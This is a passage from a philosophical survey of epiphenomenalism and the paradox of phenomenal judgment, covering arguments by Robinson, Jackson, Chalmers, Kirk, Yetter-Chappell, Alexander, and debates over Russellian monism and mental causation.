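Both inferences start from my own case. I need to know that my own groans and injuries go with pain before I can conclude anything about your pain. Critics of epiphenomenalism say that if it were true, I could not know even this about myself.

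### The self-stultification objection

A view is self-stultifying if its truth would leave nobody with a good reason to believe it. Strøm-Hansen gives Robinson's statement of the objection, which in simpler words is:

1. A report that I am having a certain experience can express knowledge only if the experience helps to cause the report.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experiences never help to cause reports.
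3. So if epiphenomenalism is true, such reports never express knowledge.

Then epiphenomenalists couldn't claim to know that injuries are followed by pain, or that Mary learned anything when she saw red. They would therefore lose their evidence both for dualism and for the claim that brains cause experiences.

Robinson denies the first premise. He thinks we find it plausible because it is true of perception. If I judge that there is a penguin in the bathtub, I know this only if the penguin helped to cause my judgment. But knowing about our own minds may not work like perception.

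He supports this by comparing the epiphenomenalist's diagram with an interactionist's, in which the pain is a link in the chain:

```
M
↑  ↘
P1   P2 → P3
```

Suppose that P3 leads to the words "I am in terrible pain". Interactionists think that P3 can convey knowledge of the pain. But on their view the pain causes P3 only indirectly, through P2, and nothing in P3 records whether the pain was among its causes. Robinson suggests that P3 conveys knowledge because it would not be occurring unless the pain had recently occurred. This is true in both diagrams. If causation matters only because it guarantees this connection, a common cause can guarantee it too.

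Robinson is right that knowledge doesn't always have to be caused by the thing known. A forecaster can know from a barometer that a storm is coming, although the future storm can't have caused the reading, because falling air pressure causes both. This leaves open whether a common cause is enough for us to know our own experiences if, as epiphenomenalists hold, those experiences never affect us.

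Dwayne Moore argued in 2012 that having a common cause is not enough to make two events relevant to each other. He imagines a twig that hits a rock where a stream forks and knocks off two grains of sand. One grain soon hits the bank, and the other drifts for a kilometre down the other branch until a log stops it. The twig caused both events, but Moore holds that neither is relevant to the other. Strøm-Hansen replies that the connection between these events is accidental, whereas epiphenomenalists think a law of nature links the physical event P1 to the pain. Moore then supposes that the first grain sticks only if the second does. Strøm-Hansen thinks it is then no longer clear that the grains are irrelevant to each other, unless one assumes that relevance requires causation, which is the point in dispute.

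Moore also argues that the link is a matter of luck, as when a stopped clock happens to show the right time. Nobody learns the time from such a clock. Under other possible laws, P1 would have produced an itch or a pang of jealousy, and we would still have said "I am in pain". Strøm-Hansen answers that the law of gravity might have been different too, yet we still know how the planets move. This answer works if we have reason to believe that the law linking P1 to pain holds in our world, so a critic can ask what that reason is.

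### Pauen's challenge and Jackson's change of mind

In 2006, Michael Pauen asked how epiphenomenalists know that any laws link our experiences to brain events. Epiphenomenalists say that these laws are separate from the laws of physics, so they must admit that a world could have our physics without them. Experiences in that world would come and go in no order.

He grants that we know what we are experiencing at each moment. But to find a law, we have to compare many occasions, which requires memory. If past experiences had no physical effects, they left no traces in the brain. I would now seem to remember a headache after every blow to the head even if some of the blows had been followed by the taste of lemon, or by no experience at all.

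Alexander Staudacher replied in the same year that nobody can prove that they aren't a brain in a vat either, but we don't conclude from this that people know nothing about tables and chairs. Physicists don't have to settle that question before they do physics. Perhaps lawless worlds are likewise so remote that epiphenomenalists don't have to rule them out. He adds that interactionists face similar challenges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar challenge for physicalists. Suppose that each experience is identical with a brain property combined with a phase of the Moon, while memory depends on the brain property alone. Nobody could discover this from memory, and physicalists don't feel obliged to refute it.

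Staudacher shows that Pauen hasn't proved that epiphenomenalists are ignorant of their own past. But an epiphenomenalist's beliefs about past experiences still differ from ordinary beliefs about tables and chairs. If I am not a brain in a vat, I have learned about tables and chairs because they affect me. If epiphenomenalism is true, no past experience has ever contributed to my belief in its laws, even if all those laws hold.

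Considerations like this led Jackson to give up his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that we know what seeing red is like because seeing red leaves a memory trace. His rough rule is that we shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Because he thinks interactionism is false, he holds that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes. By his rule, then, what she learns shouldn't go beyond the physical facts.

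He no longer thinks that the newspaper analogy helps. We can infer what *The Telegraph* says from *The Times* only because we know how newspapers work, and we know that because newspapers have affected us. Forecasters similarly learned to trust barometers by seeing storms arrive. We have no such history from which to learn about Robinson's common cause.

Jackson also explains why Mary seems to learn something nonphysical. Finding out how a thing is related to other things usually means gathering a lot of information, as when we want to know whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. He now thinks experience gives us relational information about our inner states all at once, so it seems to be information about an intrinsic quality.

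Epiphenomenalists can resist Jackson's rule by denying that we know our experiences through their effects. Chalmers, for example, holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that an experience partly justifies our belief about it.

### Agency

Some philosophers reject epiphenomenalism because it seems to make us spectators of our own actions. Baysan, who isn't an epiphenomenalist, thinks this worry applies to few versions of the view. He distinguishes eight versions, depending on whether all mental states or only some are inert, whether these states lack all effects or only physical ones, and whether they cause nothing or cause things, but not because they are mental.

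In Baysan's main example, Hilda touches a hot stove and snatches her hand away by reflex, so her agency isn't at stake. A moment later she decides to run cold water over the hand, and does so. On a view like Jackson's, her pain experience can still help to cause this action, although its painfulness plays no part. Baysan compares the experience to a red brick that breaks a window, although its colour is irrelevant. He concludes that Hilda's mental states cause her action and that she is its agent.

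This defence is available only to someone who thinks that an experience has effects but its quality doesn't, just as the brick has effects but its colour is irrelevant to them. It doesn't help a dualist who thinks that the whole experience is nonphysical and has no physical effects. That dualist can still say that Hilda's beliefs and desires are brain states that cause what she does, and Baysan thinks that these matter more to agency than qualia do. He accepts that agency would be threatened if no mental state had effects.

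Even on the milder view, Hilda is wrong about why she acted. She would say that she turned on the tap because her hand hurt, but if qualia are inert, the hurting did not cause her to do so. Baysan admits this but replies that people are often wrong about why they act and are still agents.

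## Why we say we are conscious

If experience has no physical effects, the pain in Hilda's burned hand doesn't make her say "my hand hurts". Nor does experience play any part in why people write books about consciousness.

### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers named this difficulty "the paradox of phenomenal judgment" in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* with the same title. A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about one's own experience, such as "I am having a red sensation" or "sensations are mysterious". Chalmers uses "judgment" for whatever state disposes someone to say such things and act accordingly, so zombies make judgments in this sense too.

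Chalmers's zombie twin spends long hours at a computer writing about consciousness, says he loves deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. He even laments the fate of his own imagined zombie twin, who worries about consciousness without having any. Most of what he says about his experience is false, but he must have physical causes for saying it, because his world contains no other kind. The same physical events happen in Chalmers's brain, so they also explain what Chalmers says, without any mention of experience.

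The paradox arises from four claims:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. Nobody could deduce from the physical facts that anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Together, the first two claims imply that there is a physical explanation of why people say they are conscious. The third claim says that this explanation doesn't imply that anyone *is* conscious. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth, because when we know something, its truth usually helps to explain why we believe it. For example, we judge that there are stars partly because there are stars. Chalmers thinks all four claims are probably true and that we have to find a way to accept them together.

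One might reply that neuroscientists can also explain an action without mentioning memory, and nobody concludes that memory is irrelevant. Chalmers answers that someone who knew all the neuroscience could deduce the facts about memory, so an explanation that mentions memory describes the same processes in other terms. If zombies are conceivable, the facts about experience can't be deduced this way, so we can't say the same of an explanation that mentions experience.

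For this reason, Chalmers thinks the paradox also affects type-B materialists, who identify experience with a brain state but agree that nobody could deduce the experience from the physics. They can answer that if the pain *is* the brain state, an explanation that refers to the brain state already refers to the pain. This is a good answer if the identity holds, but Chalmers disputes that it does.

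### How having an experience could justify a belief

In 1975 Sydney Shoemaker used similar reasoning to argue for functionalism. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, adapts his argument to zombies:

1. If experience is something more than the physical, every conscious person has a possible zombie twin.
2. The twin has the same beliefs about experience, formed by the same mechanism.
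3. The twin's beliefs are false and unjustified.
4. If the same beliefs, formed by the same mechanism, are false and unjustified in the twin, they are unjustified in the person too.
5. So if experience is something more than the physical, nobody's beliefs about their own experience are justified.

In 1996 Chalmers had answered such arguments by denying that how a belief is formed settles whether it is justified. On his view, my belief that I am having a red experience is justified by the experience itself, which my zombie twin lacks. He calls the relation between people and their experiences acquaintance. Anyone who has an experience is acquainted with it, even if they form no belief about it.

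Chalmers had a separate reason for thinking that our knowledge that we are conscious can't come from a causal connection. He thinks we are certain that we are conscious, and that causes can't provide certainty, because any causal connection might have failed to hold. We can know that there is a table in front of us without this certainty, even though we can't prove that we aren't brains in vats. A brain in a vat could have the same experiences as I do when I see a table. But things couldn't seem the same to me if I had no experience, because my experience is part of how things seem.

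A zombie would say all this with equal confidence. Chalmers replies that the zombie has different evidence. He adds that people who think their own evidence leaves open whether they are zombies should conclude that they are, since that would make the world simpler. His answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already count experience as part of their evidence.

By 2003 Chalmers considered this discussion "at best suboptimal" and preferred to deny that zombies share our beliefs. He compares Mary, the colour scientist, with Inverted Mary, a physical duplicate who has the experience we call green when she looks at something red. When they first see a tomato, each learns what kind of experience tomatoes cause in her, so they learn different things although their brains match exactly. Chalmers concludes that Mary's experience is part of what gives her belief its content. She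 attends to the quality of the experience and forms a concept that includes it. A zombie has no such quality to include, so Chalmers thinks its concept is empty.

On this account, an experience can be connected with a belief without causing it, because the experience is part of the belief. By contrast, my height doesn't become part of my thought when I think of "my height, whatever it is". Chalmers suggests that only experiences can be part of our concepts of them, because we are acquainted only with experiences. He limits the account to beliefs that people form by attending to a present experience, and allows that someone may be wrong about whether a given belief is of this kind.

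If Chalmers is right, a zombie's false beliefs about consciousness give us no reason to doubt our own. But his account doesn't explain why we say we are conscious. He and his zombie twin type the same sentences for the same physical reasons, and making the experience part of the belief doesn't let it affect what he types. He had noticed this in 1996, when he mentioned a similar reply and set it aside for most of the chapter.

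### Kirk's currents

Robert Kirk, who gave philosophical zombies their name and later rejected the idea, thinks nobody could be acquainted with experiences that have no effects. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, believers in inert qualia also hold that we can notice, attend to, think about and compare them. Kirk calls this access "epistemic contact". In *The inconceivability of zombies* (2008), he argues that inert qualia couldn't do any cognitive work, so physical processes would have to do it all, and those processes couldn't put anyone in epistemic contact with the qualia. For instance, to compare today's headache with yesterday's, I need stored information about yesterday's, which an inert headache couldn't provide.

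*Dualism all the way down* (Yetter-Chappell 2022) discusses Kirk's main example. Suppose the brain processes that produce our qualia also produce tiny electrical currents, which match those processes in structure but have no effect on them. We would never notice the currents, whatever they were like in themselves. But epiphenomenalists say that brain processes also produce qualia, which match them in structure and have no effect on them. Kirk asks what could put us in contact with the qualia but not the currents. It can't be anything about the brain, since the same brain processes produce both. He also doubts that it could be the intrinsic nature of something inert, or any relation to the brain that the currents couldn't share.

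Kirk also uses the currents against zombies. He imagines a zombie whose brain produces them, then supposes that the laws of nature change so that its brain produces inert qualia instead. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the zombie becomes intimately aware of its experiences, although nothing has changed in how its brain handles information. Kirk finds this incoherent. Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, gives the general form of his reasoning: anyone who can conceive of a zombie world must also be able to conceive of it turning into a world whose description is incoherent, so the idea of zombies is incoherent too.

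Yetter-Chappell replies that both the paradox and Kirk's objection combine a dualist view of experience with a physicalist view of the person who has it. If I am a body and my beliefs are brain states, inert nonphysical qualia are cut off from me. But a dualist has no reason to accept that view of the person. If qualia are nonphysical, then the subject who has them is also at least partly nonphysical, as are that subject's beliefs, desires and acts of noticing. When I notice an itch, the itch is part of my noticing, and my noticing is part of me, so no causal link is needed to connect them.

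The currents are different because they aren't part of any subject, whereas an experience must belong to someone. Kirk might suggest counting the currents and my mind together as one larger thing. Yetter-Chappell answers that this wouldn't give me access to the currents, just as counting my mind together with the Eiffel Tower wouldn't give me access to the tower. She also says that the zombie whose laws change doesn't gain contact with his qualia, because there was no subject there before the change.

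This answers the charge of contradiction, but an epiphenomenalist who accepts it has to give up a good deal. Yetter-Chappell's zombies have no beliefs, and on her preferred version of the view, our beliefs and desires are wholly nonphysical and so have no physical effects. If I say that the tea is ready, my brain produces both the words and my conscious thought about the tea, but the thought doesn't cause the words. Communication succeeds because the words lead your brain to produce a matching thought. This version also prevents Baysan from saving Hilda's agency by saying that her beliefs and desires cause her actions.

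On this account, memory also works differently from how we usually suppose. The brain keeps a trace of the physical process that produced an experience and later uses that trace to produce a similar experience, but the old experience itself contributes nothing to the new one. Yetter-Chappell quotes Anthony Rudd's complaint that this keeps only the appearance of memory. She doesn't expect everyone to like the account, and claims only that an epiphenomenalist can hold it consistently.

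### Explaining why we are puzzled

People say that they are in pain, and they also say that they can't see how pain could be a physical process. Chalmers calls the question of why physical processes give rise to experience the hard problem. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he introduces the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think there is a hard problem.

Speech is behaviour, so the meta-problem looks like a task for psychology and neuroscience. Chalmers asks for an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness, since "we find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling" would explain little. Dualists who think that experience moves the body may also be able to provide one. They could describe the steps by which the mind produces speech without mentioning that the mind is conscious, much as a programmer can describe what a program does without mentioning the chips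 it runs on.

David Armstrong suggested an answer in 1968, based on a stage illusion in which a cloth covers a woman's head and she appears headless. The audience doesn't see a head, and so seems to see that there is no head. Similarly, Armstrong suggested, we don't perceive our experiences as brain processes, and so we perceive them as something else. Chalmers objects that we often can't see someone's head, for instance when another person is in the way, and don't take them to be headless.

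He tests many proposals by applying them to beliefs. I know directly that I believe Canberra is in Australia, and I have no idea what my brain does when I believe it. But such beliefs don't strike people as mysterious the way pain or the look of red does. An explanation that relies only on our direct access to our own states, or on our ignorance of how they work, therefore leaves out what is special about experience.

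Chalmers's preferred explanation starts with colour. Vision presents colours as simple qualities on the surfaces of things, perhaps because this is an efficient way to mark which things are alike, and not because things really have such qualities. Introspection may similarly present us as standing in a simple, direct relation to the qualities we see, so that we seem to be acquainted with them. He says this is only the start of a solution.

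Researchers could test such proposals on people or by building them into computer programs. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program whose reports resemble some of ours in structure. Most people would deny that the program is conscious, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to be cautious about judging whether a machine is conscious by what it says about consciousness.

The meta-problem also provides a test for theories of consciousness. If a process is the basis of experience, we would expect it to play a central part in producing our judgments about experience. Integrated information theory has difficulty with this test, because a computer simulation with no integrated information would give the same reports as the brain it simulates. Global workspace theory does better, since it is plausible that people can report information only if it is widely available in the brain.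 But this availability doesn't explain why people find their experiences puzzling.

### Debunking and coincidence

Suppose that someone solves the meta-problem. A sceptic could use the solution in what philosophers call a debunking argument:

1. What correctly explains our beliefs about consciousness is something independent of it.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

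Atheists similarly argue that we can explain why people believe in gods without supposing that gods exist. Chalmers rejects this comparison as he rejected the one with vital spirits. People believed in gods partly to explain the order they saw in nature, but they don't believe in experience in order to explain something else.

The argument also depends on what "independent" means. A neuroscientist could explain my belief that there is a table here by describing my brain, without mentioning the table, and the same brain events could occur if there were no table. My belief is still justified as long as a table caused it. To debunk our beliefs about consciousness, the sceptic has to show that consciousness neither causes nor makes up any part of the process that leads to them. A solution to the meta-problem wouldn't show this. An epiphenomenalist has to grant that experience causes none of the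 process, but can still say that experience is part of the belief, or that acquaintance with experience justifies the belief.

Chalmers therefore constructs a related argument that avoids both of these replies. It concerns what we are disposed to say about experience, and it doesn't mention justification:

1. There is an explanation of what we are disposed to say about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
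2. If so, and if what we are disposed to say is correct, then its correctness is a coincidence.
3. Its correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So what we are disposed to say about consciousness is not correct.

Illusionists accept the conclusion. Weak illusionists hold that experience exists but lacks some of the features it seems to have, such as being nonphysical, while strong illusionists hold that there is no phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers argues that only the strong view would remove the hard problem, because the problem arises as long as there is something it is like to be us.

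According to strong illusionism, when I burn my hand, my brain registers the damage, evaluates it as bad and prepares to respond. Introspection then represents all this as a simple, awful quality that nothing really has. This view doesn't have to treat our reports of experience as true by coincidence, because it holds that they are false. Some philosophers call the view incoherent because they think an illusion is itself an experience. Chalmers disagrees, because an illusion can be just a false judgment. For instance, people tend to judge that they experience fine detail across their whole field of vision, and they are probably wrong.

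Chalmers's own objection is that people sometimes feel pain, and that nobody would if strong illusionism were true. The illusionist replies that the theory predicts we will find it obvious that we feel pain. Chalmers agrees that it does, but says his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious. Neither side can persuade the other, because the illusionist won't accept the pain as evidence and Chalmers considers it more certain than any argument against it.

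People who believe in experience have to explain why our reports of it are true. The table compares their answers with the strong illusionist's.

| View | What makes us say that we are conscious | Is it true? | What is left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong illusionism | Brain processes that misrepresent one another | No | How it can be false that people feel pain |
| Type-B materialism | Experience, which is a brain process | Yes | Why that brain process is an experience |
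| Epiphenomenalism | Brain processes that also produce experience | Yes | Why the laws match experiences to reports so well |
| Interactionism and Russellian monism | Experience, which acts on brain processes or underlies them | Yes | Why something without experience couldn't have done the same job |

Type-B materialists can reply to the coincidence argument that if experience is one of the brain processes that produce the report, no explanation of the report is independent of experience in the relevant sense. David Papineau defends this kind of physicalism in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*. He also doubts that the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts explains why people find consciousness puzzling. Chalmers relies on his older objection to the type-B view, that the identity itself has no explanation.

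Epiphenomenalists can say that the laws linking brain and experience make our reports true, so it is no accident that the reports match our experience. But then we seem lucky to have those laws. Yetter-Chappell accepts that under other laws, the brain state that now accompanies the thought "pleasure is good" would have accompanied the thought "pain is good". She argues that this shows only that we *could* have been wrong, not that we might actually be wrong, because the badness of pain is present in the mind of anyone who judges pain to be bad. To explain our luck, she suggests that a benevolent God might have chosen the laws, or that laws which make our beliefs true might be more probable from the start. Otherwise, she says, we can accept that we were lucky.

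Chalmers thinks that the best option for someone who believes in experience is to say that experience carries out the processes that lead to our reports of consciousness. He admits that this still leaves some luck if something else could have carried out those processes. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch offers a way to remove that luck. On a strong version of the phenomenal powers view, only experience could have had those effects.

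Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, questions how Chalmers formulates the problem of luck and develops another version. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main views can account for our reports, and that we can't tell which account is correct without assuming one of them. White is probably right that no explanation of the reports will settle the matter by itself. But the coincidence argument is a bigger problem for epiphenomenalists than for type-B materialists, who can say that experience causes the reports.

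### Yudkowsky and Alexander

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made a well-known version of the coincidence argument in 2008. If you concentrate on your own awareness, you may think "I am aware", and you can then say it aloud. The awareness seems to have caused the words. Inert experience seems easy to imagine when we think about driving or arithmetic, but much harder when we remember that people also talk about experience. Yudkowsky compares believing that experience is inert to concluding that a box has no effects because it never responds to anything you do, even though you can see it.

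He also objects that epiphenomenalists need both the experience of red and an unrelated physical reason why people talk about that experience. It would be simpler to say that the experience causes the talk.

Scott Alexander (2025), in the blog post *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, responds to a summary of Yudkowsky's dispute with Chalmers. The argument in the summary goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans have experiences.
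2. Humans talk at length about having them.
3. Beings without experience would be extremely unlikely to talk this way.
4. So someone who knew all the physical facts could conclude that humans very probably have experiences.
5. So experience is not something extra to the physical.

The last step is weak even if the others are sound. Chalmers denies that anyone could *deduce* experience from the physical facts, and those facts can be strong evidence of experience without allowing that deduction. A detective can infer from a footprint that a burglar was in the garden, but the burglar is still something separate from the footprint.

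Alexander rejects the claim that beings without experience would be unlikely to talk this way. He imagines zombies with all our abilities but doesn't assume that they talk about experience. Like us, they can report only some of what goes on in their minds. Shown the words "Paris in the the springtime", they may report only one "the". Someone shows one of them a rose, and it says the rose is red. How will it answer if we ask how it knows?

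The zombie will presumably say that it received some visual information and examined it. It won't describe the receptors in its eyes, because most humans know nothing about them. It also won't say that its mouth just moved, because the zombie, like a human, can tell deliberate speech from a spasm. The visual information must be laid out more like a picture than a description in words, because the zombie can draw the rose with the right number of petals and the right bend in the stem.

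Alexander then asks how the picture represents colour. If each point came with a set of numbers, the zombie would have to work out what they showed. No human can do this in a tenth of a second, even with a small grid of colour codes, but we can recognise a rose that quickly. So each point must give the zombie an immediate sense of its colour that the zombie can't break down further. If the zombie says this, Alexander can't see how this differs from claiming to experience "the mysterious redness of red".

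Chalmers had sketched a similar derivation in 1996, about a machine that sees a red tricycle. If asked how it knows that the tricycle is red, an efficiently designed machine would say that the tricycle just looks red, because the machine would have no use for information about its own sensors. It might then wonder why red looks the way it does. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* also argues that beings in a purely physical world could be puzzled by experience because of how their brains process sensory input.

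Alexander's derivation makes it plausible that the zombies would call colours simple and indescribable. It is less clear that they would also say colour experience can't be physical. We don't say this about our beliefs, even though we know them too without being able to say how. Still, the derivation gives a better reason than Moody's critics did to expect zombies to invent our kind of talk, rather than just think it possible. Functionalists can accept the derivation and deny that the beings in it lack experience, because on their view anything with all our abilities and the same internal organisation would have it. Alexander's explanation doesn't mention experience, but this doesn't prove that the beings lack it.

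Alexander's case removes the third premise in the summary, that talk of experience would be very unlikely without experience. Without that premise, someone who knew only the physical facts couldn't treat our talk as strong evidence that we are conscious. His case leaves the first premise, that we have experiences, which he accepts. It also leaves the premise that the coincidence argument depends on, that if our reports have an explanation independent of experience, their truth is a coincidence. His derivation makes that argument harder to avoid, because it helps show that such an explanation could exist.

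Alexander concedes this. Epiphenomenalists can now explain why people would talk about experience even if it had no effects, but he thinks it is still a "baffling coincidence" that we both claim to have experiences and actually have them. He suggests that his argument may help illusionists most, since they have to explain why we talk about experience without assuming that we have it, but adds that they still can't explain why we so obviously do have it.

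## Russellian monism and panpsychism as ways to give experience a causal role

Alexander is baffled by the coincidence that we claim to have experiences and really do have them. This would be easier to accept if experience helped to produce the claims. Russellian monists think it does, without interfering with physics. They believe that experience, or something simpler that makes it up, is what physical things are like in themselves, and that it underlies everything those things do.

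### What physics leaves out

Physics describes an electron's charge and mass only by what the electron tends to do, such as repel other electrons. A glass tends to break when struck, and we can explain this by how its molecules are arranged. Physics has no similar explanation for why an electron has its most basic tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* quotes Russell as writing that physics is silent "as to what it is that changes".

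Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, sets out an argument that leads from this silence to experience:

1. All physical properties are structural, which means that they consist in how things are related and how they affect one another.
2. Anything with structural properties must also have intrinsic ones.
3. Experiences are intrinsic properties, or consist of simpler intrinsic properties.
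4. We know of no other intrinsic properties.
5. We shouldn't suppose that there are unknown properties where known ones would do.
6. So the intrinsic properties of physical things are experiences, or the simpler properties that make up experiences.

Russellian monists argue that even the roundness of a ball, which seems to be a feature of the ball itself, is structural because it consists in the distances between the ball's parts.

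The second premise is more controversial. Some philosophers think that the physical world consists only of structure. Mørch replies that nothing would then distinguish the universe from a mathematical object with the same structure. Her opponents can say that physical relations, unlike mathematical ones, are causal. But she thinks that this causal element would be mysterious unless we understood it from our own experience of acting and being motivated, so their answer would reintroduce experience.

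A Russellian monist might make the weaker claim that physical things have intrinsic properties but could have existed without them. Experience would then seem inessential, much as it does on epiphenomenalism. So the second premise matters for the causal role of experience as well as for the argument that experience is everywhere.

The fifth premise is weaker because we know experience only from our own case, which gives us little basis for a conclusion about electrons. Most defenders therefore rely more on what the view would explain. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, argues that a version of the view is compatible with the key premises of both the causal argument for materialism and the conceivability argument for dualism.

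### Experiences or their ingredients

On the panpsychist version, the intrinsic properties of particles are experiences. They are presumably very simple and nothing like pain or seeing red. Panpsychists don't usually think that a table has experiences of its own, since it may just be a collection of particles that have them. Many people still find the idea incredible.

On the other version, panprotopsychism, particles have "protophenomenal" properties. There is nothing it is like to have one of these, but in the right arrangement they make up experiences. If only brains have that arrangement, only creatures with brains are conscious. An ordinary physicalist might say that charge and mass also make up experiences when arranged in the right way, so Chalmers adds that protophenomenal properties are not structural, and that someone who knew all about them and how they were arranged could deduce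 the experiences they make up.

Panprotopsychism is easier to believe about particles, but accepting it means giving up much of the argument from what we know. If nobody can say what protophenomenal properties are like, they are unknown properties of the kind we should avoid under the fifth premise. Some philosophers suggest that they are qualities nobody experiences, like the red we naturally imagine an apple has in a dark cupboard. This view, panqualityism, gives protophenomenal properties a nature we can partly grasp, but its defenders have to explain how a quality that nobody experiences becomes part of someone's experience.

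### How experience gets work without breaking closure

In Kim's example, a headache seems to make you reach for an aspirin, but a brain event is already enough to start your hand moving. A Russellian monist can reason as follows:

1. The brain event causes the movement.
2. It does so because its particles have charge, mass and other physical properties.
3. The particles have these properties because of what they are like in themselves.
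4. What they are like in themselves is experience, or the ingredients of experience.
5. So the brain event causes the movement because of experience, or because of its ingredients.

On the Russellian monist view, experience adds no extra force to the brain, and a physiologist who followed every particle would find no departure from physical law. The brain event consists of experience, so experience doesn't compete with it as a second cause.

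Whether this respects causal closure depends on how we state closure. On what Mørch calls the narrow version, every physical effect has a sufficient cause with purely physical properties. Russellian monists reject this, because they think that nothing could have only structural properties. On the broad version, every physical effect has a sufficient cause whose *structure* is entirely physical, so that physical laws cover all the causal relations. Russellian monists accept this version, and Mørch argues that it is all that the scientific evidence supports. That seems right, since physiologists have looked for unexplained forces in nerve cells, not for what charge is like in itself. Interactionists have to deny even the broad version, because they think that some causes of our behaviour fall outside the laws of physics.

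### Structural zombies and full zombies

On this view, a structural duplicate of you matches you in everything that physics describes, while a full duplicate also matches you in the underlying intrinsic properties.

| Duplicate | Could it lack experience? |
|---|---|
| Structural, with different intrinsic properties | Yes, on most versions |
| Structural, with no intrinsic properties | Only if structure can exist by itself, which most Russellian monists deny |
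| Full | No, if your experiences are made up of the intrinsic properties |

This is why Chalmers's two-dimensional argument leaves Russellian monism standing. People who conceive of a zombie may be conceiving only of a structural one.

Russellian monists can treat Mary, the colour scientist, in the same way. Her black-and-white lessons covered only structure, so she could know all of physics and still have something to learn about red. Critics reply that even if we add every protophenomenal fact to her lessons, she still won't know what red looks like. Torin Alter answers that perhaps nobody could fully convey those facts in scientific language. This blocks the objection but makes protophenomenal properties harder to investigate.

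The last row of the table doesn't hold for every version of Russellian monism. Some Russellian monists think that particles' experiences cause ours instead of constituting them. On this view, a full duplicate of us might lack our experiences if the laws connecting particles' experiences to ours were different, although its particles would still have experiences.

Russellian monists hold that, in our world, experience underlies the brain processes that make us say we are conscious, so their view seems to avoid the paradox of phenomenal judgment. But a structural zombie would also say that it was conscious. If something without experience could underlie the same processes, the feel of experience doesn't seem to explain why we say what we do. *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?* compares the view with epiphenomenalism on this point and argues against the defences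 that Chalmers and William Seager have given.

### Does the structure do all the work?

Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, turns this difficulty into a general objection. He allows that experiences might underlie charge, but denies that they would have their effects because of how they feel. For simplicity, he uses the experienced qualities of red and green as stand-ins for whatever simple qualities particles might have, and imagines three worlds:

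| World | What underlies negative charge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Red |
| 2 | Green (red underlies a kind of spin instead) |
| 3 | Either red or green, under exactly the same laws |

Red in world 1 feels just like red in world 2 but has different effects. Red in world 1 and green in world 2 feel different but have the same effects. Howell concludes that each of these properties must have two aspects, and argues:

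1. The aspect that makes two properties feel alike can come apart from the aspect that makes them act alike.
2. Every physical event has a sufficient cause in virtue of the aspect that makes properties act alike.
3. So how a property feels makes no contribution of its own to what happens.

One might object that Mitt Romney could have been president, with all of Barack Obama's powers, but that this doesn't show that Obama lacked them. Howell agrees, but says that Obama had those powers because he was president, not because he was Obama. Similarly, the red quality may have the powers of charge, but not because it is red.

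Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that the claim that red and charge can occur without each other is ambiguous. It may mean that they occur separately in some metaphysically possible world. Nothing about our world follows from that, because a cause doesn't generally have to produce its effect in every possible world. Striking a match can light it here even if matches never light under other laws of nature. Or the claim may mean that red and charge can occur separately under our own laws. That would support Howell's conclusion, but Russellian monists can deny that such separation is possible, because they count the link between red and charge as one of those laws.

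Howell, like Baysan, uses the example of a red brick that breaks a window. Alter and Coleman think the comparison helps their case. We dismiss the brick's colour because, under our actual laws, a blue brick would have broken the window too. If those laws allow only red to underlie negative charge, we can't dismiss red in the same way.

This shows that the mere possibility of a swap doesn't make experience inert. But Howell also argues that if one quality can do different jobs in different worlds, something about it other than its feel must suit it to each job. Alter and Coleman answer that a difference in the laws is enough. But Russellian monists began by insisting that something about an electron must explain its tendencies. Howell points out that if red can have the powers of charge simply because a law assigns them to it, it is hard to see why the electron couldn't have had them without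 any underlying quality. The reply therefore preserves the causal role of experience but weakens a main reason for accepting Russellian monism.

### Tying the feel to the effects

A Russellian monist could instead say that how a quality feels and what it does are necessarily connected. Howell accepts that this might avoid his argument. Alter and Coleman add that it avoids the argument completely only if the necessity holds in both directions. If red always brought negative charge with it but green could bring it too, green could still take red's place. If the necessity holds in both directions, even structural zombies are impossible.

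Howell objects that this version has lost its motivation. It seems conceivable that something could feel like red without repelling anything. To deny that this is possible, a Russellian monist must either find a hidden contradiction in it, as type-A materialists do with zombies, or accept that some conceivable things are impossible, as type-B materialists do. Either way, Howell argues, she has no reason left to prefer her view to materialism. Alter and Coleman reply that she doesn't need to claim that zombies are possible, only that they would be possible if the physical world contained nothing but structure, and that this is enough to threaten ordinary physicalism. They admit it isn't clear that she has any better reason than a type-B materialist to believe in necessities that reasoning can't reveal.

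Mørch's phenomenal powers view might supply one. If pain by its nature makes whoever feels it try to get away, we can understand how its feel is connected to its effects. Someone who thinks she conceives of pain without that tendency might then not be thinking clearly about pain. This is fairly plausible for pain, but it is much less clear what sort of feeling would by its nature make an electron repel other electrons.

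### Are all intrinsic properties inert?

In 1993 Denis Robinson raised a worry that would affect any intrinsic property, whether or not it had anything to do with experience. He extended Lewis's argument that phenomenal information concerns something inert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extension roughly as follows:

1. Let I1 and I2 be two possibilities for the intrinsic property of a quark.
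2. Everything physics tells us about the quark concerns its lawful relations to other things.
3. Those relations could be the same if the quark had I1 under one set of laws or I2 under another.
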